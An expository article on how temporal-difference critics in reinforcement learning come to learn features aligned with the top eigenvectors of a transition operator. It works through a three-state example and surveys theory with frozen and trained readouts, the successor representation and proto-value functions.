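# Spectral structure in the features of temporal-difference critics

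## Critics, features and the spectrum of a transition operator

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect reward. Many agents contain a critic, a network that estimates how much reward lies ahead of the agent's present situation. To produce this estimate, which may be a single number, the network computes many intermediate quantities, called features. Researchers examine these features to find out what the network has learned about its environment. Between 2021 and 2023, several papers proved that, under stated conditions, the usual way of training a critic pushes its features toward the top eigenvectors of a matrix of transition probabilities. These eigenvectors depend on how situations lead to one another, not on where the reward lies. If the result also holds for the agents people build in practice, a critic's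 features should resemble a map of the environment, with information about the reward largely confined to the last layer of weights. Whether it does is partly a mathematical question and partly an empirical one, and both parts require some linear algebra.

### States, values and a row of three

The usual model of the agent's world is a Markov decision process, which consists of a finite set of states, a set of actions, the probability of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s, and a reward for each step. A policy π is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. For a fixed policy, averaging the transition probabilities over its actions gives the transition operator P^π, a matrix whose entry P^π(s, s') is the probability of moving from s to s' in one step. Each row sums to 1.

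The value of a state, V^π(s), is the total reward an agent can expect from that state onward, with a reward k steps away multiplied by γ^k. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1; at γ = 0.9 a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of an immediate one. Since the future from s consists of one reward plus the discounted future from wherever the next step leads, the values satisfy the Bellman equation,

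V^π = r + γP^πV^π,

where r lists the expected immediate reward in each state. Solving for V^π gives (I − γP^π)^(-1) r. Machado, Barreto and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning with the Successor Representation*, write the solution in this form, which puts the dynamics in one factor and the reward in the other.

A very small example will do for most purposes. Take three states in a row. From the middle, a walker steps left or right with equal chance. At either end it steps inward half the time and stays put half the time. The transition operator has the rows

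- left: (1/2, 1/2, 0)
- middle: (1/2, 0, 1/2)
- right: (0, 1/2, 1/2)

With a reward of 1 on the right-hand state and γ = 0.9, the values from left to right are 2.54, 3.10 and 4.36.

### The temporal-difference update

An agent normally knows neither P^π nor r. It sees single steps: a state s, a reward, a next state s'. Temporal-difference (TD) learning turns each step into a correction of the current estimate V̂. The reward plus the discounted estimate at the next state serves as a target, and the TD error is the gap between target and estimate:

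δ = reward + γV̂(s') − V̂(s).

The estimate at s then moves by αδ, where α is a small step size.

All estimates in the three-state row start at zero, and α = 0.1. The walker begins a step in the right-hand state and collects a reward of 1, which raises the estimate there to 0.1. Later the walker steps from the middle to the right. That step earns no reward, but its target is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the middle estimate rises to 0.009 and the reward's effect begins to spread backwards along the transitions.

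In that second step the right-hand estimate stays at 0.1 because TD learning holds the target constant when it takes the gradient, which programmers call a stop-gradient. If we instead treated half of δ² as an ordinary loss and differentiated through both estimates, the right-hand estimate would fall to about 0.092, toward the lower estimate next to it. Machado, Rosenbaum and colleagues (2017), in *Eigenoption Discovery Through the Deep Successor Representation*, train a network with a TD loss and mark in its diagram the connections along which no gradient flows back.

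If the walker visits all states equally often, the estimates move on average in the direction r + γP^πV̂ − V̂. The update therefore multiplies the critic's current predictions by P^π in every round of training, which is the first reason to suspect that the eigenvectors of P^π matter. A Monte Carlo critic has no such term because it is fitted to the complete discounted sum of rewards. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) compares the two methods on a two-state process, where both converge to V^π but along qualitatively different paths.

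### Features and readout

With three states one can store a number for each. With the screens of a video game one cannot, and a network has to compute the value from its input. The last stage of that computation is linear. Write φ(s) for the outputs of the last hidden layer in state s and w for the final weights, the readout. Then V̂(s) = φ(s)·w, or for all states at once

V̂ = Φw,

where Φ has one row per state and one column per feature. Each column assigns a number to every state, so one can draw it over the environment like a heat map. A critic that predicts several things at once, such as the values of several actions, has a matrix W in place of w.

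This notation is older than deep learning. Machado, Barreto and colleagues recall that researchers used to fix the features in advance and learn only the readout; Deep Q-Network, an agent that learned Atari games from pixels, made it common to let a network learn both. The TD error then changes the readout by αδφ(s) and the feature vector of state s by αδw. In a real network, the second change passes through weights that all states share, so it also alters the features of other states. Much of the difficulty of the theory arises because the direction of each change depends on the current value of the other quantity.

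Mixing a critic's features by any invertible matrix leaves every prediction unchanged if the readout undoes the mixing. For example, a critic of the three-state row with the features (1, 1, 1) and (1, 0, −1) can represent the same value functions as one with (2, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 2), because the second pair is the sum and difference of the first. For this reason, the theorems mostly concern the span of the features, the set of all their weighted sums, rather than individual features. Experimenters compare spans by a subspace distance, which runs from 0 for the same span to 1 for orthogonal ones. These theorems are not enough to support a claim such as "unit 17 is the second eigenvector."

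### Eigenvectors as pictures of a layout

An eigenvector of P^π is a nonzero function u on the states that satisfies P^πu = λu for some number λ, its eigenvalue. At state s, P^πu is the expected value of u at the next state, so from every state, the expected value of u after one step is λ times its current value. If λ is close to 1, u changes slowly along transitions. If λ is close to 0, the expected value after one step is close to 0, and if λ is negative, the expected value has the opposite sign from the current value.

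The three-state row has three eigenvectors, which can be calculated without using any reward. The first, (1, 1, 1), has eigenvalue 1 and doesn't distinguish between states. Every transition operator has this constant eigenvector, because its rows sum to 1. The second, (1, 0, −1), has eigenvalue 1/2 and encodes position by sloping from one end of the row to the other. (To check it at the left end, half of 1 plus half of 0 is 1/2.) The third, (1, −2, 1), sets the middle against the two ends. Its eigenvalue is −1/2, which is negative because a walker in the middle always moves to an end.

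The top eigenvectors are the ones whose eigenvalues have the largest real parts. A change in the dynamics can change which eigenvectors are top, even if the eigenvectors themselves stay the same. *Notes on Randomized Algorithms* (2020) gives the example of a two-state chain that stays in its current state with probability p and switches with probability q = 1 − p. Its eigenvectors are always (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 1 and p − q. If the chain stays put nine times in ten, (1, −1) is a slow function with eigenvalue 0.8, but if it switches nine times in ten, the same vector has eigenvalue −0.8.

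### Reversible dynamics

The eigenvalues of the three-state row are real because its matrix is symmetric, but a weaker condition, reversibility, is enough. Let μ(s) be the long-run fraction of time that the walker spends in state s. The chain is reversible if μ(s)P^π(s, s') = μ(s')P^π(s', s) for every pair of states, which means that the walk, once settled, looks statistically the same forwards and backwards. In *What is the relation between Slow Feature Analysis and the Successor Representation?*, Seabrook and Wiskott (2025) explain that a reversible chain has real eigenvalues and eigenvectors, that the eigenvectors are orthogonal when each state is weighted by μ(s), and that ordering them by eigenvalue, from largest to smallest, ranks them from smoothest to most jagged. If every state can also reach every other and the chain has no fixed period, the top eigenvalue is 1 and all the rest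 lie strictly between −1 and 1.

If the walker in the row moves right with probability 3/4 and left with probability 1/4, staying put when it runs into an end, the matrix is no longer symmetric. The chain is still reversible, because in the long run the walker crosses between any two neighboring states equally often in each direction. The sloping eigenvector becomes (1, 0.24, −0.19), with eigenvalue 0.43, and is now steepest near the left end, where the walker seldom goes. The eigenvectors therefore reflect both the layout and the policy. This matters when interpreting a critic's features because an agent's policy has usually been trained on a reward, in which case P^π already contains some trace of that reward before the critic learns anything.

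If the row is bent into a ring and the walker prefers the clockwise direction, the chain is no longer reversible and complex eigenvalues appear. Seabrook and Wiskott's *A Tutorial on the Spectral Theory of Markov Chains* (2022) pairs reversible chains with undirected graphs and non-reversible chains with directed ones, and treats the reversible setting as the easier. Seabrook and Wiskott accept reversibility for simplified settings, such as a grid world with a nearly uniform policy, but consider most environments and policies to be non-reversible. They also note that papers that plot eigenvectors as functions over the state space often assume reversibility without stating it, since complex-valued vectors are hard to plot this way, so such plots should be read with a little care.

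### Two other matrices with the same eigenvectors

Much of the literature uses the successor representation or the graph Laplacian instead of working directly with P^π, and switches fairly freely among the three.

The successor representation goes back to Dayan (1993), in *Improving Generalization for Temporal Difference Learning*, who argued that a learner should generalise between two states according to how similar their successors are, and that TD methods can learn a representation with this property. Distance in space is often a poor guide. Two points on opposite sides of a wall may lie close together and still be many steps apart, and their successors differ accordingly. The matrix is

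Ψ = (I − γP^π)^(-1) = I + γP^π + γ²(P^π)² + …,

and its entry for s and s' is the expected discounted number of visits to s' from a start in s. In the three-state row, at γ = 0.9, the left-hand state has the entries 4.36, 3.10 and 2.54, which add up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The value function is Ψr. A reward of 1 on the right-hand state therefore picks out the last column of Ψ, and that column is the list of values already given, 2.54, 3.10 and 4.36. To learn Ψ by TD, one replaces the reward with a signal that is 1 in a chosen state and 0 elsewhere, and repeats this for each state. Any such stand-in for the reward is a cumulant.

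The eigenvectors carry over in two lines. If P^πu = λu, then (P^π)^k u = λ^k u, and summing the series gives

Ψu = u / (1 − γλ).

This step does not require symmetry. When the eigenvalues are real, it preserves their order, because 1/(1 − γλ) increases with λ, and it widens the gap between the two largest. With γ = 0.9, for example, the eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −1/2 become 10, 1.82 and 0.69.

The graph Laplacian is built from a graph whose nodes are the states, with an edge between two states when one step leads from one to the other. It is defined as L = D − A, where A is the matrix of these connections and D is the diagonal matrix of its row sums, the degrees. At each state, Lu is the sum of the differences between u there and u at each neighbour. The product u·Lu is the sum of squared differences across all edges, so eigenvectors with small eigenvalues change little from neighbour to neighbour.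 On a chain of three states, the squared differences for the slope (1, 0, −1) add up to 2, and dividing by the squared length of the vector, also 2, gives an eigenvalue of 1. For (1, −2, 1), the same calculation gives 18/6 = 3.

If staying put at an end counts as a loop, every state in the row has degree 2, so P^π = D^(-1)A = I − L/2. Scaling a matrix and subtracting it from the identity does not change its eigenvectors, so P^π and L have the same eigenvectors, with the largest eigenvalues of P^π corresponding to the smallest of L.

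| Eigenvector | Picture | P^π | Ψ at γ = 0.9 | L = D − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | all states alike | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1) | slope along the row | 1/2 | 1.82 | 1 |
| (1, −2, 1) | middle against ends | −1/2 | 0.69 | 3 |

When degrees differ, the eigenvectors agree only up to a rescaling. Many papers use the normalised Laplacian, D^(-1/2)(D − A)D^(-1/2), which is symmetric for any undirected graph. If u is an eigenvector of D^(-1)A with eigenvalue λ, then D^(1/2)u is an eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian with eigenvalue 1 − λ. The 2017 paper by Machado and colleagues proves the corresponding result for the successor representation under a uniform random policy, and the later paper adds the condition that the environment must be deterministic and symmetric. Rescaling by D^(1/2) does not change the eigenvectors' directions if every state has the same number of actions, as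 is common in benchmark problems.

The eigenvectors can differ when the degrees are unequal, as in the three-state row without its loops. A walker at an end must then step inward, and the middle state has degree 2 while the ends have degree 1. The top eigenvector of P^π is still constant, but the corresponding eigenvector of the normalised Laplacian is (1, √2, 1). The plain Laplacian L shares the constant and slope eigenvectors with P^π, but its third eigenvector is (1, −2, 1), whereas that of P^π is (1, −1, 1). Anyone who compares a critic's features with "the Laplacian eigenvectors" therefore has to specify which Laplacian, and an apparent mismatch may be due only to unequal degrees.

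### Proto-value functions

The idea of using such eigenvectors as features came well before any theorem about what TD learning does on its own. Mahadevan (2005), in *Proto-Value Functions*, built a graph from the transitions an exploring agent had seen, computed the smoothest eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, and proposed them as building blocks for every value function on that state space. These eigenvectors became known as proto-value functions, and their construction ignores rewards entirely. In a three-room grid world with 1,260 states and one rewarding goal, ten of these functions gave a recognisable approximation of the optimal value function, and twenty gave a fairly accurate one. On a 20-by-20 grid, they produced much smaller errors than polynomial features, which got worse as their degree increased.

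In *Proto-value Functions*, Mahadevan and Maggioni (2007) show how directly plots of eigenvectors can reflect an environment's layout. Their environment has two rooms joined by a single door, with 57 accessible states in all. The second eigenvector is negative throughout one room and positive throughout the other, and the third varies inside only one of the rooms. The second eigenvector separates the rooms without any room labels because the random walk rarely gets through the door, so a function that changes sign there changes slowly along most transitions.

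The same paper explains why these functions should suit value prediction. Suppose P^π is reversible, and write the reward as a weighted sum of its eigenvectors, with weight a_k on u_k. The formula for Ψu then gives

V^π = Σ_k [a_k / (1 − γλ_k)] u_k.

In the value function, the reward's weight on each eigenvector is multiplied by 1/(1 − γλ_k), which is large for the slow directions. In the three-state row, a reward on the right-hand state has weights 0.33, −0.50 and 0.17 on the three eigenvectors as written above. In the value function these become 3.33, −0.91 and 0.11. Leaving out the third eigenvector changes no state's value by more than 0.23.

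If the reward is in the middle state instead, symmetry makes the slope's weight exactly zero. The top two eigenvectors can then produce only a constant, 3.33 everywhere, while the true values are 3.10, 3.79 and 3.10. The errors are still small, but the estimate doesn't distinguish between the states. Mahadevan and Maggioni recognize that the best eigenvectors to keep are those with the largest full coefficients, and that finding them requires the reward. Since the reward is unknown at the outset, they keep the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. They also warn that a value function can be far from smooth when the discount factor is low.

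They argue for leaving the reward out because features of the layout transfer to other tasks in the same environment and capture bottlenecks and symmetries that hold whatever the task is. They add that an agent that has not yet found the reward would build its features on a bad estimate of it. They grant that including the reward is natural and useful in planning problems, where an accurate model is available, and that some methods that do so have performance guarantees. According to Machado and colleagues (2021), proto-value functions were not widely adopted as ready-made features for value prediction. Machado and colleagues instead use the same eigenvectors to direct exploration.

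In all of this work, a person chose eigenvectors as the features, and an algorithm then computed them. In a modern agent, the critic's features start from random weights and change in response to errors in predicting reward. Good predictions alone do not determine what the features become. In the earlier three-state row, with the reward on the right, one critic could have a single feature, (2.54, 3.10, 4.36), which is the value function itself, and a readout of 1. Another could have the three eigenvectors as features and a readout of (3.33, −0.91, 0.11). Both predict every value equally well, but someone interpreting them would find the reward encoded in the first critic's features and in the second critic's readout, since the second critic's features encode only the layout. Which of the two a trained critic resembles depends on the path that training takes. The question is then whether TD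 learning arrives at the eigenvectors when it is trained only to predict reward.

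## Theory when the readout is held fixed

TD learning singles out the top eigenvectors, which show up first in its errors. This is easiest to see in a critic that has no features and stores one number per state. Lyle and Rowland (2021), in *On The Effect of Auxiliary Tasks on Representation Dynamics*, begin with that case, then give the critic features and freeze its readout, which keeps the equations linear. Lyle's thesis covers the same results in more detail and changes one assumption.

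### How the error in a table of values decays

Lyle and Rowland take the average TD update over equally visited states and replace its small separate steps with continuous time t, so that with a step size of 0.1, ten rounds of updates make up one unit of t. The estimates then follow

dV_t/dt = r − (I − γP^π)V_t.

The true values satisfy r = (I − γP^π)V^π. Substituting this for r gives an equation for the error alone:

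d(V_t − V^π)/dt = −(I − γP^π)(V_t − V^π).

The reward has dropped out. It still affects the size and shape of the error at the start, but from then on only the transitions and the discount matter. The solution is

V_t − V^π = exp(−t(I − γP^π))(V_0 − V^π),

where the exponential of a matrix is the usual power series with a matrix in place of the number. Applied to an eigenvector of P^π with eigenvalue λ, this matrix multiplies it by exp(−t(1 − γλ)). If we write the initial error as a weighted sum of eigenvectors, each weight therefore shrinks at its own rate, 1 − γλ, without affecting the others.

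For the three-state row at γ = 0.9, each part's rate and the fraction of it remaining at t = 5 (about fifty rounds at a step size of 0.1) are as follows.

| Eigenvector | λ | Rate 1 − γλ | Fraction of the error left at t = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0.1 | 0.61 |
| (1, 0, −1) | 1/2 | 0.55 | 0.064 |
| (1, −2, 1) | −1/2 | 1.45 | 0.0007 |

An error that starts with equal parts of all three is almost constant across the row by t = 5, because TD learning shrinks the other two parts faster than the constant one. Lyle and Rowland prove that the direction of the error converges to the top eigenvector, which is the constant one, from almost every starting point (the exceptions are starts with no constant part). They also prove that, for K tables of values with different random starts, the subspace spanned by the K errors converges to the span of the top K eigenvectors. The argument resembles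 the power method, which finds a matrix's leading eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix.

The 2021 paper ranks eigenvalues by absolute value and requires all the absolute values to differ. This excludes the three-state row, which has eigenvalues 1/2 and −1/2, even though the errors there still separate. They separate because the rate 1 − γλ depends on the sign of λ, and Lyle's thesis accordingly ranks the eigenvalues by value. The two rankings differ for a chain with eigenvalues 1, 1/2 and −0.8. Ranking by absolute value would put the jagged third eigenvector second, although its part of the error has a rate of 1.72 and disappears first. Absolute value is the right ranking for an algorithm that replaces the whole estimate with r + γP^πV in each round, because each round multiplies each part of the error by γλ.

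TD errors are sorted by eigenvalue because the TD target contains an estimate. A Monte Carlo target contains none, so all parts of the critic's error decay at rate 1 and the error shrinks without changing shape. An n-step TD target lies between the two, with n actual rewards followed by an estimate. Lyle and Rowland's solution for that case gives a rate of 1 − (γλ)^n. With n = 5, the three rates in the row become 0.41, 0.98 and 1.02, so the constant part still decays more slowly, but the other two now decay at almost the same rate. With n = 2, those two decay at exactly the same rate, since squaring removes the sign of λ. An agent with long n-step targets should therefore show less of this sorting than one with single-step targets.

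### Why global structure arrives late

In *Learning Dynamics and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Lyle, Rowland and colleagues (2022) use the same formula to argue that TD learning fits the non-smooth parts of the value function early and picks up its global structure only late in training. If the top eigenvectors describe global structure, TD learning would learn them last, which seems to conflict with its movement toward them.

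The 2021 result describes the critic's error, and the 2022 result describes its estimate. With the reward on the right-hand state of the row and all estimates starting at zero, the estimates at t = 5 are 0.58, 1.08 and 2.28, while the true values are 2.54, 3.10 and 4.36. Each estimate is too low by about 2 (1.96, 2.02 and 2.08), so the error is nearly constant across states, as the 2021 result predicts. The differences between neighbouring states are already close to correct, at 0.51 and 1.20 against true differences of 0.56 and 1.25, but the critic has yet to learn the overall level. In a larger environment, it would also be slow to learn other smooth patterns. For example, when a single door joins two rooms, a difference in value between the rooms lies mostly along an eigenvector with an eigenvalue near 1, so the critic learns that difference nearly as late as the level.

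It helps to split the estimate into two terms:

V_t = exp(−t(I − γP^π))V_0 + [I − exp(−t(I − γP^π))]V^π.

The first term is what remains of the initial estimates, and it comes to resemble the top eigenvectors as it fades. The second is what the critic has learned so far, and the critic finishes learning its jagged parts first. Lyle's thesis describes intermediate estimates as biased toward the top eigenvectors. This holds for the first term, and for the whole estimate when there is no reward, but it can fail when the critic starts at zero. In the row at t = 1, the estimate's weights on the three eigenvectors are 0.32, −0.38 and 0.09. The slope's weight is larger in magnitude than the constant's, although in the finished value function the constant's weight is more than three times the size of the slope's.

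Lyle and colleagues measure a function's smoothness by its expected variation, the sum over states of the gap |V(s) − E[V(s')]| between a state's value and the expected value of the next state. For an eigenvector, this equals |1 − λ| times the sum of the absolute values of its entries. The TD loss similarly gives less weight to smoother errors. When the eigenvectors are orthogonal and have unit length, an error of size c along one of them contributes c²(1 − γλ)² to the squared TD error. In the row, equal errors along the three eigenvectors would contribute in the proportions 0.01, 0.30 and 2.10, whereas a Monte Carlo loss would count them equally. The TD loss can therefore be small when the values have a large but nearly uniform error. At t = 5 in the example above, every value is about 2 too low, but the expected TD errors are only 0.17, 0.20 and 0.23.

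Real value functions usually have weight on both kinds of eigenvector. Lyle and colleagues computed the eigenvectors for a near-optimal policy in Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, using a discretised state space. The smooth eigenvectors dominate the value function, but it also has a sharp discontinuity, which requires some weight on eigenvectors with negative eigenvalues. They then ran tabular TD and tracked the error along 25 of the smoothest eigenvectors and 25 with negative eigenvalues, to illustrate how the rate of convergence depends on the eigenvalue.

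### One frozen head

Now let the critic compute its values from features, V = Φw, and keep the readout w at its initial value. The TD gradient for the features, with step size α, is

dΦ/dt = α(r + γP^πΦw − Φw)wᵀ.

The bracket is a column with one expected TD error per state, and each state's feature vector moves by that state's error times w. All the feature vectors therefore move only along the direction of w, and their components perpendicular to w never change.

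With two features and w = (1, 0), for example, the first feature is the value estimate. It follows the same equation as a table of values and converges to V^π, while the second feature keeps its random initial values. Any other nonzero frozen w gives the same result after a rotation and a change of scale. With K features, one direction in feature space comes to hold the value function and the other K − 1 keep their initial values.

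A single frozen head does not produce a map of the environment. Because the readout w is fixed, the features have to absorb all the information about the reward, which is the reverse of what the spectral theorems might suggest. The top eigenvectors appear only in the error along w as it shrinks. If w were zero, the features would not move at all, which can happen once the readout is also trained.

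Freezing the readout is mainly a mathematical convenience, though Lyle and Rowland point out that some methods do train features and readout separately. Their model also assumes that each state's row of Φ can change without altering any other row, that there is no sampling noise, and that all states are visited equally often. None of these assumptions holds exactly for a neural network that computes all the rows from shared weights.

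### Many frozen heads

To move the features in every direction, one can attach many heads to them. Suppose M heads all predict the same value function, each with its own readout w_m, which is drawn at random and then frozen. Researchers call this an ensemble. Adding up the gradients gives

dΦ/dt = α[r(Σ w_m)ᵀ − (I − γP^π)Φ(Σ w_m w_mᵀ)].

Each head adds a positive amount to every diagonal entry of the matrix Σ w_m w_mᵀ, whatever the signs of its weights, while the off-diagonal contributions tend to cancel. As the number of heads M grows, the matrix divided by M approaches the identity, so no direction in feature space is left out. In the sum Σ w_m, which multiplies the reward, positive and negative weights cancel, and the average over heads shrinks roughly as 1/√M.

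Lyle and Rowland take the limit of infinitely many heads with Gaussian weights, and they do so in two ways. If the weights have variance 1 and the step size is 1/M, the reward term vanishes and

dΦ/dt = −(I − γP^π)Φ, so that Φ_t = exp(−t(I − γP^π))Φ_0.

Every feature now follows the equation that the value error followed earlier. The features do not depend on the reward vector r, even if the environment gives reward constantly, because the heads' reward contributions to the features act in opposite directions and cancel.

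If the weights instead have variance 1/M and the step size is 1, the sum Σ w_m tends to a random Gaussian vector ε rather than zero, and the equation gains a term rεᵀ. The features then converge to V^πεᵀ, whose columns are all multiples of the value function. The top eigenvectors appear only in the difference between the current features and this limit. So in this idealised model, whether the features contain information about the reward after long training depends on how the weights and step size are scaled, which is unrelated to the environment.

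Even under the first scaling, the reward still affects the features when the number of heads is finite. With 100 heads, the entries of the average readout have magnitude about 0.1, and each feature eventually settles near 0.1 times the value function, with a random sign. For the row with the reward on the right, the constant part of this contribution grows toward about 0.33, while a constant part initialised at 1 decays. The two are equal at about t = 14, at 0.25 each, and after that the contribution from the reward is larger. The reward-free description is therefore accurate at first, and it stays accurate for longer with more heads.

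Lyle and Rowland also solved the equations numerically for a four-room grid with 105 states and no reward, using ten features. The features barely changed with one frozen head, but with 20 or 200 frozen heads they came to resemble smooth eigenvectors, as the theorem predicts. The outcome was different when the heads were also trained.

### Features without any reward

When the reward is zero everywhere, V^π is also zero, the two scalings lead to the same equation, and the features take the place of the error. Lyle and Rowland prove that, in the limit of many frozen heads, the span of K features converges to the span of the top K eigenvectors for almost every initialisation.

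An agent can learn about its environment's layout from a signal that is always zero, because repeated TD updates filter its random initial features through the environment's transitions. Each update pulls a feature's value at a state toward γ times the feature's expected value at the next state. Patterns that flip sign from one state to the next nearly cancel in this average, while patterns that change slowly survive it. A Monte Carlo critic in the same environment would shrink its random features toward zero without filtering them, so it would learn nothing about the layout.

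The theorem concerns the span, and the individual features do something that looks quite different. Start two features on the three-state row at (3, −1, 1) and (−1, 3, 1). In terms of the eigenvectors, these are the constant plus the other two, and the constant minus the other two. At γ = 0.9 and t = 5 they have become

- first feature: (0.67, 0.61, 0.54)
- second feature: (0.54, 0.61, 0.67)

Both features are now close to constant. The first makes an angle of about 5 degrees with the constant vector, down from 58 at the start, and with more time both angles go to zero. Their difference still distinguishes between states, though plots of the individual features would barely show this. Half the difference was (2, −2, 0) at the start and is now (0.065, −0.001, −0.063), almost exactly a multiple of the slope (1, 0, −1). Subtracting one feature from the other cancels the constant and exposes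 the next eigenvector. The general proof likewise combines K features to isolate the top K eigenvectors one at a time.

Meanwhile, all the components shrink. The constant part decays most slowly, at rate 1 − γ. By t = 20 it has fallen to 0.14 of its initial weight and the slope to 0.00002, a ratio of about 8,000 to 1. A subspace distance ignores lengths, so it would show an excellent match with the top two eigenvectors even though a little noise would wipe out the second. Lyle and Rowland describe this as a risk of collapse, especially in large environments where an agent may go a long time without seeing any reward.

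How much structure emerges before the collapse depends on the spacing of the eigenvalues. The unwanted part of the span fades as exp(−γ(λ_K − λ_{K+1})t), so it fades slowly when λ_K and λ_{K+1} are close. In the three-state row with two features this gap is 1, but in larger environments it is often tiny. A row of 100 states built in the same way has eigenvalues cos(πk/100) for k = 0 to 99, and the gap between the tenth and eleventh is about 0.009. With ten features and γ = 0.9, the unwanted part falls to 37% of its initial size at about t = 120, when the constant part has shrunk to 0.000006 of its own initial size. With γ = 0.99, the unwanted part reaches 37% at about t = 109, when the constant part is at about a third of its initial size and the part along the tenth eigenvector is at 0.005 of its initial size. A theorem about the limit of infinite time is therefore weaker evidence about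 a real critic than it first appears, especially when the discount is far from 1.

### Infinitely many random cumulants

One way to prevent the collapse is to give the heads something other than zero to predict. In the next scheme Lyle and Rowland analyse, head m predicts the discounted sum of its own random cumulant r_m, a vector with one mean-zero random number per state. The readouts are again random and frozen, with variance 1/M.

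The reward term in the feature equation is now Σ r_m w_mᵀ. By the central limit theorem, as the number of heads grows, this sum approaches a random matrix Z with one column per feature. The columns are independent Gaussian vectors with the same covariance Σ as the cumulants. With Ψ again standing for the successor representation, the features follow

Φ_t = exp(−t(I − γP^π))(Φ_0 − ΨZ) + ΨZ

and converge to ΨZ. The value function of a reward r is Ψr, so each feature ends up as the value function of a single random reward. There are infinitely many cumulants, but they reach K features only through the K columns of Z.

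The covariance of each final feature is ΨΣΨᵀ. If the cumulant is independent across states with unit variance, this becomes ΨΨᵀ, whose eigenvectors are the left singular vectors of the successor representation Ψ. These vectors are orthogonal and ranked by how strongly Ψ amplifies white noise along them. For the three-state row, they are also the eigenvectors of P^π, because P^π is symmetric, and the amplification factors are the eigenvalues of Ψ, which are 10, 1.82 and 0.69. On average, then, 96% of a feature's squared length lies along the constant vector, 3% along the slope and 0.5% along the third eigenvector.

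That is a strong tilt toward the top eigenvectors, but Lyle's thesis distinguishes it from the result without reward, where the third eigenvector disappears from the span of two features. With random cumulants, its share stays at about 0.5% however long training continues, and the two features span a random plane that is close to the plane of the top two eigenvectors but does not converge to it. The exact result still holds only for the difference between the features and their limit ΨZ, which aligns with the top eigenvectors as it shrinks.

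Singular vectors and eigenvectors also differ when P^π is not symmetric. For the walker from the previous section who steps right with probability 3/4, the top eigenvector is still (1, 1, 1), but at γ = 0.9 the top left singular vector of Ψ is proportional to (0.90, 1, 1.10), with its largest entry at the end where the walker spends most of its time. This chain is reversible, so reversibility is not enough to make the two sets agree. An experimenter who compares a critic's features with "the spectrum" of the environment has to choose between eigenvectors and singular vectors, and this theorem gives a reason to choose singular vectors when the critic has many random side tasks.

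Lyle and Rowland give a further justification for the singular vectors. They show that if the reward is unknown and each state's reward is an independent Gaussian draw, the top K left singular vectors of Ψ are the K features that represent the value function with the least expected squared error. In the three-state row, the top two leave out only 0.5% of the value function's expected squared length. Mahadevan and Maggioni kept the smoothest eigenvectors because they did not know the reward in advance. For symmetric dynamics, the result shows that their choice was optimal under the Gaussian assumption about the reward.

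If one head predicts the agent's actual reward alongside infinitely many other heads of the same size, its contribution to the features vanishes. The reward can still influence the features through the policy, which determines P^π, but side tasks can weaken even that influence. Lyle and Rowland consider frozen heads that predict values under several policies, with equal numbers of heads for each. In the limit of many heads, the features follow the transition operator of the average policy. If each head gets a deterministic policy chosen at random from all possible ones, the average is the uniform random policy, and the operator that shapes the features does not depend on what the agent has learned to do. Discount factors average out in the same way. To keep the tasks apart, Lyle and Rowland suggest initialising the heads for different tasks in orthogonal directions of feature space, so that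 each policy's transition structure is represented in a separate part of the features.

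## Theory when features and readout are trained together

An ordinary critic trains its readout along with its features, and two papers analyze this case. Tang and Munos (2023), in *Towards a Better Understanding of Representation Dynamics under TD-learning*, track the prediction error and the features during training. Le Lan, Tu and colleagues (2023), in *Bootstrapped Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, work out where the features can converge. The results that involve eigenvectors require a readout that adapts instantly to the features and, in their cleanest form, at least as many cumulants as states. Under those conditions, the features move toward the top eigenvectors without shrinking as they did under frozen readouts.

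### The coupled equations

Suppose the critic predicts several values at once. Let R be the matrix of rewards or cumulants, with one row per state and one column per task, and let W hold one readout per task. The true values V^π = ΨR then also form a matrix. Let D be the diagonal matrix of the visit frequencies μ(s). The expected TD errors, weighted by how often the agent visits each state, are

Δ = D[R − (I − γP^π)ΦW],

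and TD learning moves the two sets of weights by

dΦ/dt = η_Φ ΔWᵀ and dW/dt = η_W ΦᵀΔ,

where η_Φ and η_W are the learning rates. The first equation is the one from the frozen case, except that W now changes. In the second, a feature's readout weight rises if the feature tends to be large in states where the target exceeds the estimate.

Each equation now contains products of the unknowns, which is why nobody can solve the pair by taking a matrix exponential. The difficulty is visible in the predictions themselves. For a single task, the two updates together give

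dV̂/dt = (η_Φ‖w‖² I + η_w ΦΦᵀ)Δ.

When w is frozen, only the first term is present and ‖w‖² is constant, so the equation is linear. When Φ and w are trained together, the bracket changes throughout training, and its second term can mix the eigenvectors. If Φ and w both start at zero, neither changes. Tang and Munos note that there is no general guarantee about how this joint system behaves. They look for scalar quantities that can only move in one direction during training, rather than solving the system.

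### When TD learning is gradient descent

One such number measures the error of the predictions. Write K = D(I − γP^π) and define

E = ½ Tr[(ΦW − V^π)ᵀK(ΦW − V^π)],

where the trace adds up one term per task. K is positive definite, so E is zero only when every prediction is exact. Tang and Munos prove that, if the dynamics are reversible, the coupled TD equations are exactly gradient descent on E.

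The proof compares two expressions. Since R = (I − γP^π)V^π, the TD errors are Δ = −K(ΦW − V^π), and the features therefore move along −K(ΦW − V^π)Wᵀ. Differentiating E with respect to Φ gives ½(K + Kᵀ)(ΦW − V^π)Wᵀ, because a quadratic form brings out both a matrix and its transpose. The two agree up to sign when K is symmetric, which is the same condition as reversibility. The same comparison works for the readout, and together they give

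dE/dt = −(‖dΦ/dt‖²/η_Φ + ‖dW/dt‖²/η_W).

So E falls until both sets of weights stop changing. The first term is what training the features adds, beyond what a critic with fixed features would achieve at the same point.

For one task with error v(s) in state s, E has a more readable form:

2E = (1 − γ) Σ μ(s)v(s)² + (γ/2) Σ μ(s)P^π(s, s')[v(s) − v(s')]².

The first sum measures the error at each state, with a small weight when γ is close to 1. The second measures differences in error across transitions. In the three-state row at γ = 0.9, a constant error of 2 gives E = 0.2, while the error (2, 0, −2), which is smaller in average magnitude, gives E = 0.73. Smooth errors are therefore still penalized only weakly when the readout is trained too, as they were in the frozen critic, where this slowed learning.

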